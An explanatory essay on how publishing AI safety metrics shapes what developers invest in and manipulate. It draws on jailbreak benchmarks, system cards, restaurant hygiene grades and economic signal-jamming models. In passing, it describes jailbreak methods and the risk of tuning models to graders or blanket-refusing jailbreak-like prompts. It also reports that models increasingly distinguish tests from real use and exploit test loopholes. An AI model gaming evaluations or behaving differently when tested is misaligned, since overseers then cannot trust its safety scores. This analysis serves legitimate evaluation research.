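# How publishing safety metrics changes what AI developers invest in and what they manipulate

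## What safety figures AI developers publish, and who uses them

AI developers publish figures on how safely their systems behave. A typical one is the share of harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, that a chatbot answers instead of refusing. Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and xAI (maker of Grok) publish many such figures when they release a model. Industry bodies and non-profit groups also test or grade these companies.

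Outsiders rely largely on published figures to estimate how safe an AI system is, and they buy, invest or regulate accordingly. A *published figure* is any number or grade about the system's safety that reaches the public. *Underlying safety* is how safe the system is in use, meaning how often it helps someone do harm, deceives the person using it, or damages something while carrying out a task. Outsiders cannot observe this directly because conversations are private, the worst harms are rare, and each customer sees only a small part of what the system does. A developer can therefore gain from a better figure whether or not its system has become any safer.

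### How a test becomes a score

To produce most safety figures for chatbots, someone chooses test prompts or tasks, runs the model on them, grades the answers and reports a rate. The choices made at each step affect the figure.

Take a test of jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules, often by dressing up a forbidden request as a role-play or a form to fill in. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measured how well eight freely downloadable models hold up against such prompts. (MLCommons is a consortium that runs standard tests for AI.)

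The team tested twelve models on about 12,000 prompts that MLCommons had published. From the prompts that drew an unsafe answer from at least two models, they took the 75 in each of eleven harm categories that the most models had answered safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 per category, 264 in all. The procedure favours requests that most models refuse when asked plainly, because a jailbreak is meant to get past a refusal. The resulting rate therefore does not measure how often models give unsafe answers in ordinary use.

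Each model received every prompt as written, and again after the team had reworked it with known jailbreak techniques. Other language models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on two separate scales, one for whether it treated the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gave information that would materially help someone carry out the act. In nine of the eleven categories, an answer that scored 2 on either scale counted as unsafe.

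Across the eight models, 11.08% of answers to the plain prompts (234 of 2,112) were unsafe, compared with 18.65% of answers to the jailbreak prompts. MLCommons calls this 7.57 percentage-point difference the resilience gap. Each model also gets a grade, based on how its unsafe rate compares with that of a fixed reference model. A model earns "Very Good" if its rate is at most half the reference rate and "Poor" if it is at least three times the reference rate. Only "Excellent" has an absolute threshold, set at one unsafe answer in a thousand.

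Measured against human labels, the graders passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. They cannot have made errors at those rates across the whole test, because the reported unsafe rate would then have been at least 37.9%, about twice what it was. Presumably the labelled answers were harder to judge than the rest. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute percentages as precise, and put more trust in comparisons between models.

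They also kept the reworked prompts and the make-up of the grading system secret. A developer who had them could train a model on the test or tune its answers to the grader. Even with this secrecy, a good score can be hard to interpret. Three of the five larger models gave *fewer* unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Those models may be robust, but they may also have failed to understand the scrambled requests, or have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains. A model that does the latter scores better on jailbreaks but may still answer the same harmful question when a user asks it plainly.

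### The main kinds of figure in 2026

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) groups the behaviours that the company tests into abuse potential (how easily a user can misuse the model), concerning propensities (such as deceiving the user) and dual-use capabilities (skills such as hacking, which serve attackers and defenders alike). Developers' own figures mostly fit that division. Crash rates and outside grades of whole companies complete the list.

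| Kind of figure | Who produces it | What the developer can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-answer rate | Mostly the developer, sometimes an outside tester | In its own tests, the prompts, the grader and the version tested; in a secret outside test, little except the model |
| Dishonesty rate | Mostly the developer, often with an adapted public test | The grading rules, and any training on the public questions |
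| Dangerous-capability test | The developer, with some outside experts | The version tested, how hard testers push it, and the level that counts as alarming |
| Crash rate of driverless cars | Mostly the operator | Where and when the cars drive, and the human drivers chosen for comparison |
| Outside grade of a company or product | Non-profit groups | The documents it publishes and its answers to questionnaires |

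The most familiar safety figure is the rate at which a model gives harmful answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, instead reports the share of harmful prompts that the model handled harmlessly. This was 94.67% when software called the model directly and 99.53% on claude.ai, the consumer site, where standing instructions on safety accompany every conversation. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, scored 96.34% and 98.54% respectively, so it looks safer than Fable 5.1 when called directly but less safe on claude.ai. The system card also reports how often each model refused harmless requests, which matters because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful prompts.

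Comparing companies is even harder. The main test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses difficult conversations, modelled on real use, that the company's existing models were not yet handling well. OpenAI introduced it because the older tests had become too easy to show progress. OpenAI cautions that even its own scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and prompts change between them.

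Developers measure dishonesty with tests such as MASK, which pressures a model to contradict its own stated beliefs. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives a dishonesty rate of 1.90%, against 0.67% for the previous version. xAI had changed the grading so that answers in which the model is obviously playing a role do not count as lies. The change is defensible, since playing a role is not lying, but it can only lower the rate. Five days after release, xAI issued a corrected MASK result.

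A high score on a dangerous-capability test is a bad result, because it shows that the model could help someone do serious damage. Anthropic tested whether its new model could help people make known biological weapons. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the company treats anything above 0.80 as notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58 against an expert average of 0.221. A developer that wants to release a model would prefer low scores, so the credibility of the results depends on how hard the testers tried to get high ones. A model can also score low because it refuses to answer, and Anthropic took several of its scores from an earlier version with the refusals trained out. No single score could show whether the model could replace the rare experts needed for *novel* weapons. The company judged that the model could not, and described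 this judgment as uncertain.

Low scores could also miss dangerous capabilities before release, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Operators of driverless cars publish crashes per million miles on the road, beside an estimate for human drivers. The crash rate reflects underlying safety much more closely than results on any set of test prompts, because a crash is the harm itself. The comparison with human drivers is less reliable. A fleet that keeps to mapped city streets in good weather meets different hazards from the average driver, and someone has to choose which human crashes to compare with the fleet's.

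Some outside organizations combine many observations into a single grade. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, while DeepSeek of China, Mistral of France and xAI failed. The reviewers worked partly from the companies' own documents and from a questionnaire that five of the nine returned, and returning it is one of the indicators. A company can thus raise its grade by writing things down, which may be good but is different from making a model safer. Product reviewers depend less on the company's cooperation. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, tested Grok through the phone app, the website and the chatbot's account on the social network X, and its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall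 risk "Unacceptable".

### System cards and safety frameworks

Developers publish most of their own safety figures in a *system card* (some companies call it a model card), the report that accompanies a model and includes its safety test results. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and the company ran most of the tests itself. Developers also revise cards after publication. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 and revised it repeatedly that month, in one case because a misconfigured test had distorted the health-test scores.

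Publishing a card began as a custom, and some companies have skipped it. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing anything about its safety testing, although the company had committed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be transparent about risk assessments and their outcomes.

A *safety framework* is a document in which a developer states which test results would trigger which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such risk-management efforts are voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of them by law. Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance document for California's transparency act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

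OpenAI applied its framework in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests of Astra, it could no longer rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined in the framework. It planned to open the model's advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first. A threshold can also be so lenient that it triggers nothing. In 2025 xAI's condition for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misbehaviour by an AI system. The 50% limit is also odd, since Grok 4.6, at 1.90% on xAI's altered grading, would fall far below it.

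### Who acts on the figures

The first group to use these figures is customers, especially businesses choosing a model to build into their own products. Maple and colleagues count purchasing, release decisions and reports to regulators among the uses that a benchmark may have to support. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that greater transparency would help consumers, the public and future policymakers make better-informed decisions, provided that independent parties can verify what companies publish.

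Regulators can order a model suspended. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department did this to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release, citing national security. Such an order depends on what officials believe a model can do, and published capability tests are one source they can consult. Investors also have a reason to read these tests, since a developer earns no revenue from a suspended model.

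The last users of these figures are the developers' own staff or committees, who review test results before a release. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute wants the company to stop its leaders from overruling the group. A flattering figure is useless or harmful to these reviewers because they need to know how safe the model is. The sales department needs a number that compares well, and the same tests often have to serve both purposes.

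### The argument in five steps

1. Outsiders react. When a published figure improves, they raise their estimate of underlying safety, and the developer gains sales, cheaper capital or lighter supervision.
2. Developers anticipate the reaction. They count that reward when they decide what to spend on safety work.
3. They overinvest in the figure and neglect the rest. Spending on measured behaviour goes past the point where another unit is worth its cost to society, and work on unmeasured dangers loses staff and computing time to it.
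4. They may manipulate the figure, which means raising it without raising underlying safety. Publishing only the favourable tests is one way.
5. A reporting rule fixed in advance might help. Before it knows the results, the developer binds itself to what it will measure, how it will measure it and what it will publish. That removes the chance to pick among results afterwards. It leaves the reward for a high score in place, so it could stop selective reporting and still fail to reduce overinvestment.

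## Whether buyers, investors and regulators react to published figures

The argument's premise is that outsiders react when a published figure changes, meaning that they change what they do. For example, customers buy more of the product or pay more for it, investors bid up the company's shares, or a regulator allows something it would otherwise have forbidden. An office manager who reads that a chatbot has become safer has not reacted if they renew the same contract at the same price.

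### Smooth and threshold reactions

In a smooth reaction, the developer's reward rises a little with every improvement in the score. In a threshold reaction, the reward stays flat until the score reaches a cut-off and then jumps.

Suppose a safety test gives scores out of 100, and customers pay a developer $500,000 more for each extra point. Each point is then worth the same whether the model scores 80, 90 or 96. Now suppose that customers ignore the score, but a regulator allows release only at 90 or above, and release is worth $10 million. Scores vary between runs, say along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. A model that averages 90 passes half the time. If the developer raises the average to 91, the model passes 69% of the time, so that one point is worth about $1.9 million. The same improvement is worth about $30 for a model that averages 80, because it will almost certainly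 fail either way, and about $11,000 for one that averages 96.

A threshold mainly motivates developers whose models score close to it. They have a strong reason to gain a point by any available means, including manipulation. The developer of a very unsafe model has almost no reason to make it slightly safer, and the developer of a model well above the threshold can stop improving it. The more precise the test, the narrower the range of scores in which the threshold motivates developers.

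Many published figures produce both kinds of reaction. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, for example, gives both a percentage of unsafe answers and a grade. The limit for "Very Good" is 50% of the reference rate. A buyer who reads only the grade will therefore see a clear difference between models at 50% and 51% of that rate, though a buyer who compares percentages will hardly distinguish them.

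### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County gave restaurants letter grades based on their hygiene scores, and tax records showed how customers responded. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's governing board voted to make restaurants display their hygiene results, and from January 16, 1998 inspectors issued a card after each visit. A score of 90 or more earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C. Below 70, the card showed the score itself. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years before this, but restaurants had not displayed a card in the window.

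Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched the inspections to sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. The timing of the policy helped them separate its effect from other changes. Inspectors came at random times, so some restaurants had cards while similar ones were still waiting. Cities within the county also adopted the display rule on different dates, and until a city did, its restaurants could choose whether to show the card.

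Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. Afterwards, where display was mandatory, revenue rose 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and 0.7% at B-grade restaurants, and fell 1% at C-grade restaurants, compared with before the policy. Average revenue was about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth about $13,000 a year more than a B.

Where display was voluntary, an A raised revenue by only 3.3%, and restaurants with lower grades did not do significantly worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that residents had heard only about the mandatory rule and assumed that a restaurant without a card had not been inspected yet. A restaurant with a B could then hide it without losing business. An AI developer that publishes no system card is in a similar position if its customers do not know that competitors publish them.

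Average inspection scores also rose, from about 75 to 90 over the three years, but part of the increase came from changes to the scoring rules. In July 1997 the county stopped counting the inspector's overall impression, which added about 8 points. After allowing for this and a smaller change in March 1998, Jin and Leslie estimated that mandatory display raised scores by 4.4 points and voluntary display by 3.25.

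The letter grades also made scores bunch at the cutoffs, as expected. Before the cards, scores were distributed smoothly. Afterwards an unusually large number fell at exactly 90, the minimum for an A, with a smaller cluster at 80. Restaurants may have cleaned up until they expected an A and then stopped. Jin and Leslie thought it more likely that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. Restaurants lost 2 points for a dirty toilet and 3 for signs of cockroaches, so overlooking one violation could turn an 88 into an A.

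### Whether the food became safer

Jin and Leslie used hospital records to check whether kitchens had become cleaner. Admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County in 1998, while they rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Admissions for other digestive illnesses, which restaurants do not cause, rose slightly in Los Angeles. Using both comparisons, Jin and Leslie estimated that mandatory cards had cut food-related admissions by 20%. They argued that customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall.

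This became the study's best-known result. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the hospital finding in 61% of the debates it identified. But the finding did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined it.

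While designing a randomized trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, they noticed that hospital admissions for food poisoning varied too much for a trial to detect even a 20% effect. They reexamined the Los Angeles data to see why the effect had been so clear there. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are far more common than admissions. In the late 1990s, Los Angeles had about 1,700 confirmed salmonella cases a year and about 213 salmonella admissions.

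The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years before the grade cards. Its main source appears to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. By 1998 the outbreak was fading across the region. Reported salmonella fell that year by about 20% in Los Angeles and by about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. Ho and colleagues then applied the original calculation to the other counties of Southern California, none of which had changed its grading policy, as if they had introduced cards in 1998. They found an effect as large as the one in Los Angeles.

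The original regression also had a flaw, which is clearest when Los Angeles is compared with the rest of Southern California. Ho and colleagues measured changes in admissions in logarithms. Between 1995–1997 and 1998–1999, food-related admissions fell by 0.19 (about 17%) in both areas, while other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 in the rest of the region. A correct comparison therefore gives an effect of about zero.

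The original regression, however, used a single trend for the neighbours across both kinds of illness. Their fall in food poisoning and their rise in other illnesses averaged out to a nearly flat −0.05. Compared with that trend, the ordinary fall in food poisoning in Los Angeles looked like an improvement of 0.15, and the ordinary rise in other illnesses looked like a deterioration of 0.14. The difference between the two was an apparent effect of −0.28, a fall of about a quarter.

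In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) agreed that the decline in Los Angeles is statistically insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, but found it pronounced compared with the centre and north of the state. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, which is possible because restaurant chains and suppliers cross county lines. But this does not easily explain why salmonella fell twice as fast in Orange County as in Los Angeles, and Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them.

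Ho and colleagues did not re-test the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so their work does not affect the finding that Los Angeles restaurants earned more for higher grades. Nobody has shown that the grades reduced illness, but that effect has not been disproved either. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader pointed out that sounder study designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects.

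Evidence from San Francisco supports the finding that customers react to published figures. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with the city and the review site Yelp to post hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Purchase intentions fell by 12% at restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher ones. The researchers then added a warning to the pages of restaurants that scored below the city's cut-off for poor conditions. Although the warning was based on the same inspection results, intentions fell by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive another.

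### How people choose among AI systems

Diners understand the products they choose among, but people choosing an AI system often cannot judge its quality even after using it. Economists call a market with this problem a "market for lemons", after bad used cars that look like good ones. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) created such a market in *When Life Gives You AI*, an online experiment with 330 people.

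Each participant made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for correct answers. A good system was right 90% of the time and a lemon 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons.

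Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. A last group, which faced nine lemons and one good system, also saw the quality of the data behind each system and could identify the good one with certainty.

The accuracy labels did not significantly change how often people delegated, but participants with labels picked significantly fewer lemons in all three markets. Where three systems were lemons, they earned 36 coins more per block of ten decisions than people without labels, or about 1.2 more correct answers. The gain was about 0.8 answers with six lemons and too small to distinguish from zero with nine. In the nine-lemon market, three lemons and one good system shared the high label, so a person who chose among them would be right only about a third of the time, worse than the 50–60%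 that Erlei and colleagues expected from people working alone.

Participants with full information got about three more answers right out of ten than those who saw only names. They delegated only 58% of decisions, although they could identify a system that was right nine times out of ten.

In this experiment, a better label drew customers from competing systems but did not lead more people to use AI. That is enough to give a developer a reason to improve its label. However, the labels measured accuracy rather than safety, the experiment's design ensured they were true, and no developer in it could respond to them.

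People's expectations also affect how strongly they react. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), participants guessed which of three contestants in an old television game show was telling the truth. They then saw an AI adviser's guess and could switch to it. The advisers were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

When participants did not know how good the worst adviser was, they relied on it and were less accurate than they had been alone. When they knew its success rate, they relied on it less and the loss of accuracy disappeared. Knowing the best adviser's success rate made no difference, because participants had already assumed that the AI was good. If AI buyers similarly assume that a well-known chatbot is safe, a bad safety figure will reduce its developer's sales, while a good one will add little. Such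 a developer would have more reason to avoid publishing a bad figure than to work for an excellent one.

### Investors and claims about AI

Investors can react within days, and they can change their minds. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) covers about 2,300 companies listed on China's domestic stock exchanges from 2018 to mid-2025, excluding software and financial firms. Its subject is "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI without investing to match. Because the study concerns claims about AI in general, it applies to published safety scores only by analogy.

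The study measured AI talk by how often a company mentioned AI in its reports, giving extra weight to mentions that went with slides scored as exaggerated by an AI model that reads images and text. It measured real investment from patents, from software and data assets on the balance sheet, and from the share of pay that went to technical staff. A company counted as AI washing if its talk ranked in the top 30% of its industry and its investment over the following four quarters stayed in the bottom half. About 12% of the quarterly observations met both conditions.

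In the week around an earnings announcement, one standard deviation more talk about AI went with a stock return about 1.3 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the market. The rise was no smaller for companies that were AI washing, or overstating their investment in AI, so investors did not at first distinguish them from companies that had actually invested. Over 180 days the gain disappeared. Among the washing companies, an extra standard deviation of talk went with a return about 7 percentage points lower, while companies that had actually invested did better.

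Funds that make frequent trades bought shares in companies that talked a great deal, including those engaged in washing. Long-term holders, such as social security funds, followed real investment and reduced their stakes in washing companies.

The reversal is weaker evidence than the initial rise. Wen and Guo identified washing companies partly by their investment in the year after the claim, which nobody could know on the day of the claim. A company that ran into trouble would cut investment and lose market value at the same time, producing the same pattern even if investors never recognized that its claim was empty.

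Even a complete reversal may come too late to remove the incentive, because a company that sells shares or borrows during the first weeks keeps the money. Among the companies that had the most difficulty raising money, more AI talk predicted slightly less real investment later. An AI developer in the middle of a funding round could likewise raise money on a flattering safety figure, if its investors pay attention to safety figures.

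### Whether the premise holds for AI safety

None of these studies measured how anyone responds to an AI safety score. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue that markets could respond to safety information, but they do not measure whether markets respond to safety figures. Insurers could charge less to cover a safer system, auditors could certify it, procurement offices could require minimum standards, and investors could examine the risks before committing money.

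Their formula for the value of an AI investment helps to show when a buyer would care:

*risk-adjusted value = E − λσ*

Here *E* is the expected return, *σ* is its standard deviation, and *λ* is how strongly the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a company expects to gain $1 million from an AI system, with a standard deviation of $400,000. If *λ* is 1, the system is worth $600,000 to the company. If a good safety figure convinces the company that the standard deviation is only $300,000, the value rises to $700,000, and the developer could charge up to $100,000 more. If *λ* is 0.1, the same figure raises the value by only $10,000. Tomei and colleagues think *λ* is low during periods of hype about AI, which is when developers might be selling most.

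A stronger reason to doubt the premise is that the harm a model causes may fall on someone other than the buyer. A diner who chooses a dirty restaurant gets sick himself, but a company that builds a chatbot into its website is not the one harmed if the same model helps a stranger make a weapon. The expected return in the formula covers only the buyer's own gains and losses, unless someone adds the harm to others. Buyers may therefore care whether a model deceives its user or damages files, but ignore how it answers questions about viruses. They may also want different things. In a 2005 article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Leslie cautioned that a standard grade for health insurers would probably not work as restaurant grades had, because consumers disagree about what makes an insurer good.

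According to Tomei and colleagues, uncertainty about risk is a major barrier to large companies adopting AI, so these customers seem to care about some kinds of safety. But providers have responded by offering unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses. A customer with such a promise has less reason to study test scores.

Even if customers ignore safety figures, the figures can still affect what developers sell, because regulators and release rules can restrict products. For example, a result in OpenAI's own tests led it to plan initial restrictions on Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions, which limited what it could sell and to whom. The US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows that government action can affect an entire product, although it is unclear how much any published test influenced that decision.

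In both examples, the reaction comes only when a figure crosses a threshold, so it affects developers near that threshold. A limit as lenient as xAI's on dishonest answers gives a developer no reason to improve. If customers are indifferent, published safety figures will have little influence on most developers most of the time, but a very strong influence on those whose model is about to cross a threshold.

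## Why developers overinvest in the figure even when nobody is fooled

When outsiders react to a published safety figure, developers will work on the figure as well as on safety, even if outsiders know this and mark every figure down to allow for it. Economists call this *signal jamming*. Developers spend resources on improving a signal, and although outsiders expect and discount the effort, no developer gains by stopping alone.

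### Managers' careers and company earnings

*Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), by the economist Bengt Holmström, explains why managers work harder than their contracts require even though this doesn't fool their employers. Nobody knows how talented a manager is, including the manager, so employers judge talent from results, which also depend on hard work and luck. Managers do extra work because good results look like talent and raise their future pay. Employers expect this and subtract the usual amount of extra work before they judge, so a manager who stopped doing it would seem less talented.

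The extra work isn't necessarily wasteful. Holmström concluded that career motives can do good or harm, depending on how well the manager's gains match the employer's. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some of the mathematics and found the results qualitatively unchanged.

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) applied the logic to companies whose managers care about the share price. Many economists doubted that such managers would sacrifice the long term, because investors are hard to fool and inflating this year's earnings at next year's expense would only lower the share price.

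In Stein's model, managers can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year. They might cut customer service, for example, or charge prices that slowly drive customers away. Investors cannot tell these choices apart from ordinary costs and revenues, but they do see earnings and use them to forecast profits. They know that managers inflate earnings and correct for it exactly, so the share price is right. Stein still describes managers as "trapped", because investors would apply the same correction to a manager who stopped inflating earnings and would therefore underestimate the company's profits.

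His formula for how far they go is:

*c′ = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα / r]*

Here *c′* is how much the company gives up next year to move the last dollar of earnings into this year. The other terms are *r*, the return shareholders require; *π*, the fraction of their shares that managers are about to sell; and *α*, the weight investors put on current earnings when they forecast later ones. Suppose *r* is 10%. Managers who never sell shares keep moving earnings into this year until the last dollar costs $1.10 next year, which is best for the company. If they sell 2% of their shares and *α* is 0.3, they continue until it costs $1.19, and they reject projects that return 15%. The distortion grows as investors rely more on current earnings. If *α* is 0.6, the last dollar costs about $1.26.

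This also explains why managers of young companies may feel less pressure. These companies' current earnings reveal little about their future, so *α* is small. Stein repeats a joke told by analysts of high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive."

Share prices rise when companies announce investments. Stein showed that this is not evidence that managers invest enough, though some economists had cited it as such. If managers reject every project that returns less than 19%, the projects they do announce must be very good, and investors should welcome them. Likewise, praise for a developer's new safety project is not evidence that the developer funds enough safety projects.

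Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2026), in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, studied a related motive. In their theory, managers who know that a setback is temporary cut investment to raise earnings and show strength, while managers of clearly strong companies don't need to. They found evidence of such cuts when share prices came under pressure after a 2003 scandal over trading at mutual funds. Managers in their theory know more than investors do, whereas managers in Stein's do not, so the evidence supports the idea that managers distort investment to impress investors better than it supports Stein's particular mechanism.

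### A small model of a safety figure

A simple model carries this reasoning over to AI. It is an illustration, with invented numbers that nobody has estimated for a real developer.

*published figure = underlying safety + e + noise*

Underlying safety differs between developers, with a variance of 4, so a typical developer is about 2 points above or below average. Noise is luck in the test, such as which prompts it included, and has a variance of 1. The developer chooses *e*, its effort to raise the figure through methods such as training the model on requests that resemble the test prompts. Each unit of effort adds one point to the figure.

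Outsiders see only the figure. They must decide how much of a good result to credit to safety and how much to luck, and the best rule is to credit the share of the variance that comes from safety:

*b = variance of safety / (variance of safety + variance of noise) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8*

When the figure rises by one point, outsiders raise their estimate of underlying safety by 0.8, which is the reaction strength. They increase the developer's reward by the same amount.

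Effort *e* costs the developer *e²/2*, so a little more effort costs *e* per unit. That extra effort earns *b* per unit, so the developer adds effort until *e = b = 0.8*.

The effort also does some good, because a model that has learned to refuse requests like those in the test will refuse some real ones too. Suppose this is worth 0.2 to society per unit of effort. Society's net gain is then *0.2e − e²/2*, which reaches its maximum of 0.02 at *e* = 0.2. At the developer's choice of *e* = 0.8, the net gain is 0.16 − 0.32 = −0.16. The loss from overinvestment is the difference, 0.18, or *(b − 0.2)²/2* in general.

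In this model, the developer ignores the real benefit of its effort. Outsiders may well know that effort does some good and pay for the benefit they expect. But they pay the same whether or not the developer delivers that benefit, so the payment does not affect the developer's choice.

### Why the effort continues

Outsiders in the model can work out that the developer will choose 0.8, so they subtract 0.8 from the figure before they estimate safety. If the average developer has an underlying safety of 10, its figure averages 10.8, and outsiders correctly estimate 10. The effort has cost the average developer 0.32 and gained it nothing.

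The table shows what the developer earns on average, after paying for its effort.

| | Developer makes no effort | Developer makes effort of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders expect no effort | 10.00 | 10.32 |
| Outsiders expect effort of 0.8 | 9.36 | 9.68 |

If the developer stops while outsiders still expect 0.8, its figure averages 10. Outsiders subtract 0.8, get 9.2, and conclude that the developer is probably less safe than average. They lower their estimate by 0.8 of the 0.8 shortfall, or 0.64, to 9.36. Stopping saves the developer 0.32 in effort but loses it 0.64 in reputation.

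If outsiders always guessed its effort correctly, the developer would do best by making none, which would earn it 10. But if they expected none, it could earn 10.32 by making some. Outsiders can see this, so they do not believe a promise to stop. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

Developers overinvest in this way only if outsiders cannot see the effort. If outsiders could see it, they would subtract the actual amount, and a developer would gain nothing by raising the figure this way. Effort would then fall to zero unless outsiders also rewarded its real benefit. Zero is slightly too little, at a loss of 0.02. Outsiders must also know roughly how much effort to expect. They could not make the right correction if developers differed in ways outsiders could not observe, such as their willingness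 to manipulate the figure.

Signal jamming is hard to detect in data because all developers do it to a similar degree. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs that developers optimize for the capability tests they publish, or report results selectively. It compared models' estimated abilities on tests for which a leading developer had published a result with their estimated abilities on tests for which none had, and found no statistically significant difference. This is some evidence against heavy gaming by particular developers. But the method estimates each test's difficulty together with each model's ability, so if all developers worked equally hard on a test, it would probably just look easier. The comparison also covered capabilities, where the incentives may differ from those for safety.

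### How a more precise figure can increase the waste

Now suppose the test is much noisier, because it has few prompts or an unreliable grader, and the noise variance is 12 instead of 1. Outsiders attribute only 4/16 of any difference to safety, so *b* is 0.25. The developer sets effort at 0.25, close to the efficient 0.2, and the loss is about 0.001. Improving the test so that the noise variance falls back to 1 would multiply the loss by more than a hundred.

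| Noise variance | Reaction strength and effort | Loss from misdirected effort | Outsiders' remaining uncertainty about safety (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.320 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.180 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.000 | 3.2 |
| No figure published | 0.00 | 0.020 | 4.0 |

Publishing no figure produces a loss of 0.02, because developers then make no effort. If only effort is considered, publishing a figure with a noise variance below 6 is worse than publishing none.

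That judgment leaves out what outsiders learn, which is the reason for publishing figures. The precise test leaves them with an uncertainty of 0.8, against 3.0 for the noisy one. If each unit of uncertainty removed is worth more than about 0.08 to society, the precise test is better overall despite the waste. That value depends on the decisions people make with the figure. The information might be very useful to a regulator choosing whether to suspend a model, but not to a customer who would buy the same chatbot anyway.

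Adding prompts of the same kind makes a test more precise, and so strengthens the reward for working on that kind of prompt, but it doesn't make the test more relevant. If the prompts are closer to real use, or kept secret as MLCommons did with its reworked jailbreaks, a developer has to improve its AI system more generally to raise its score. In the model, this raises the real benefit above 0.2, and at 0.8 the same effort that was so wasteful would be exactly the right amount.

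### Useful imprecision in accounting

Accounting researchers reached a similar conclusion about precision before anyone published chatbot safety scores. They study *real effects*, the changes in a company's decisions that result from what it must measure and disclose. Kanodia (2006), in *Accounting Disclosure and Real Effects*, criticized earlier research for treating a company's future payouts as fixed, which meant disclosure could only help investors guess them. Shareholders mostly get their money by selling shares, so managers have to care how investors will interpret each decision.

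Kanodia and Sapra (2016), in *A Real Effects Perspective to Accounting Measurement and Disclosure*, argue that accounting affects managers' decisions, and examine how those decisions change when managers must disclose things they already know. Their central warning is that more accurate share prices do not always lead to better use of resources. Similarly, published safety figures could help outsiders estimate safety more accurately while developers spend their money less effectively.

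In lecture slides, Xu Jiang of Duke University gives two conditions for such distortions (Jiang, in *Real effects of accounting disclosures*). Managers must care about the company's short-term price as well as its long-term value, and they must know something that they cannot credibly tell investors. If either condition fails, managers choose efficiently. An AI developer probably meets both during a funding round, because it needs investors to think well of it now and knows more about its models than it can prove.

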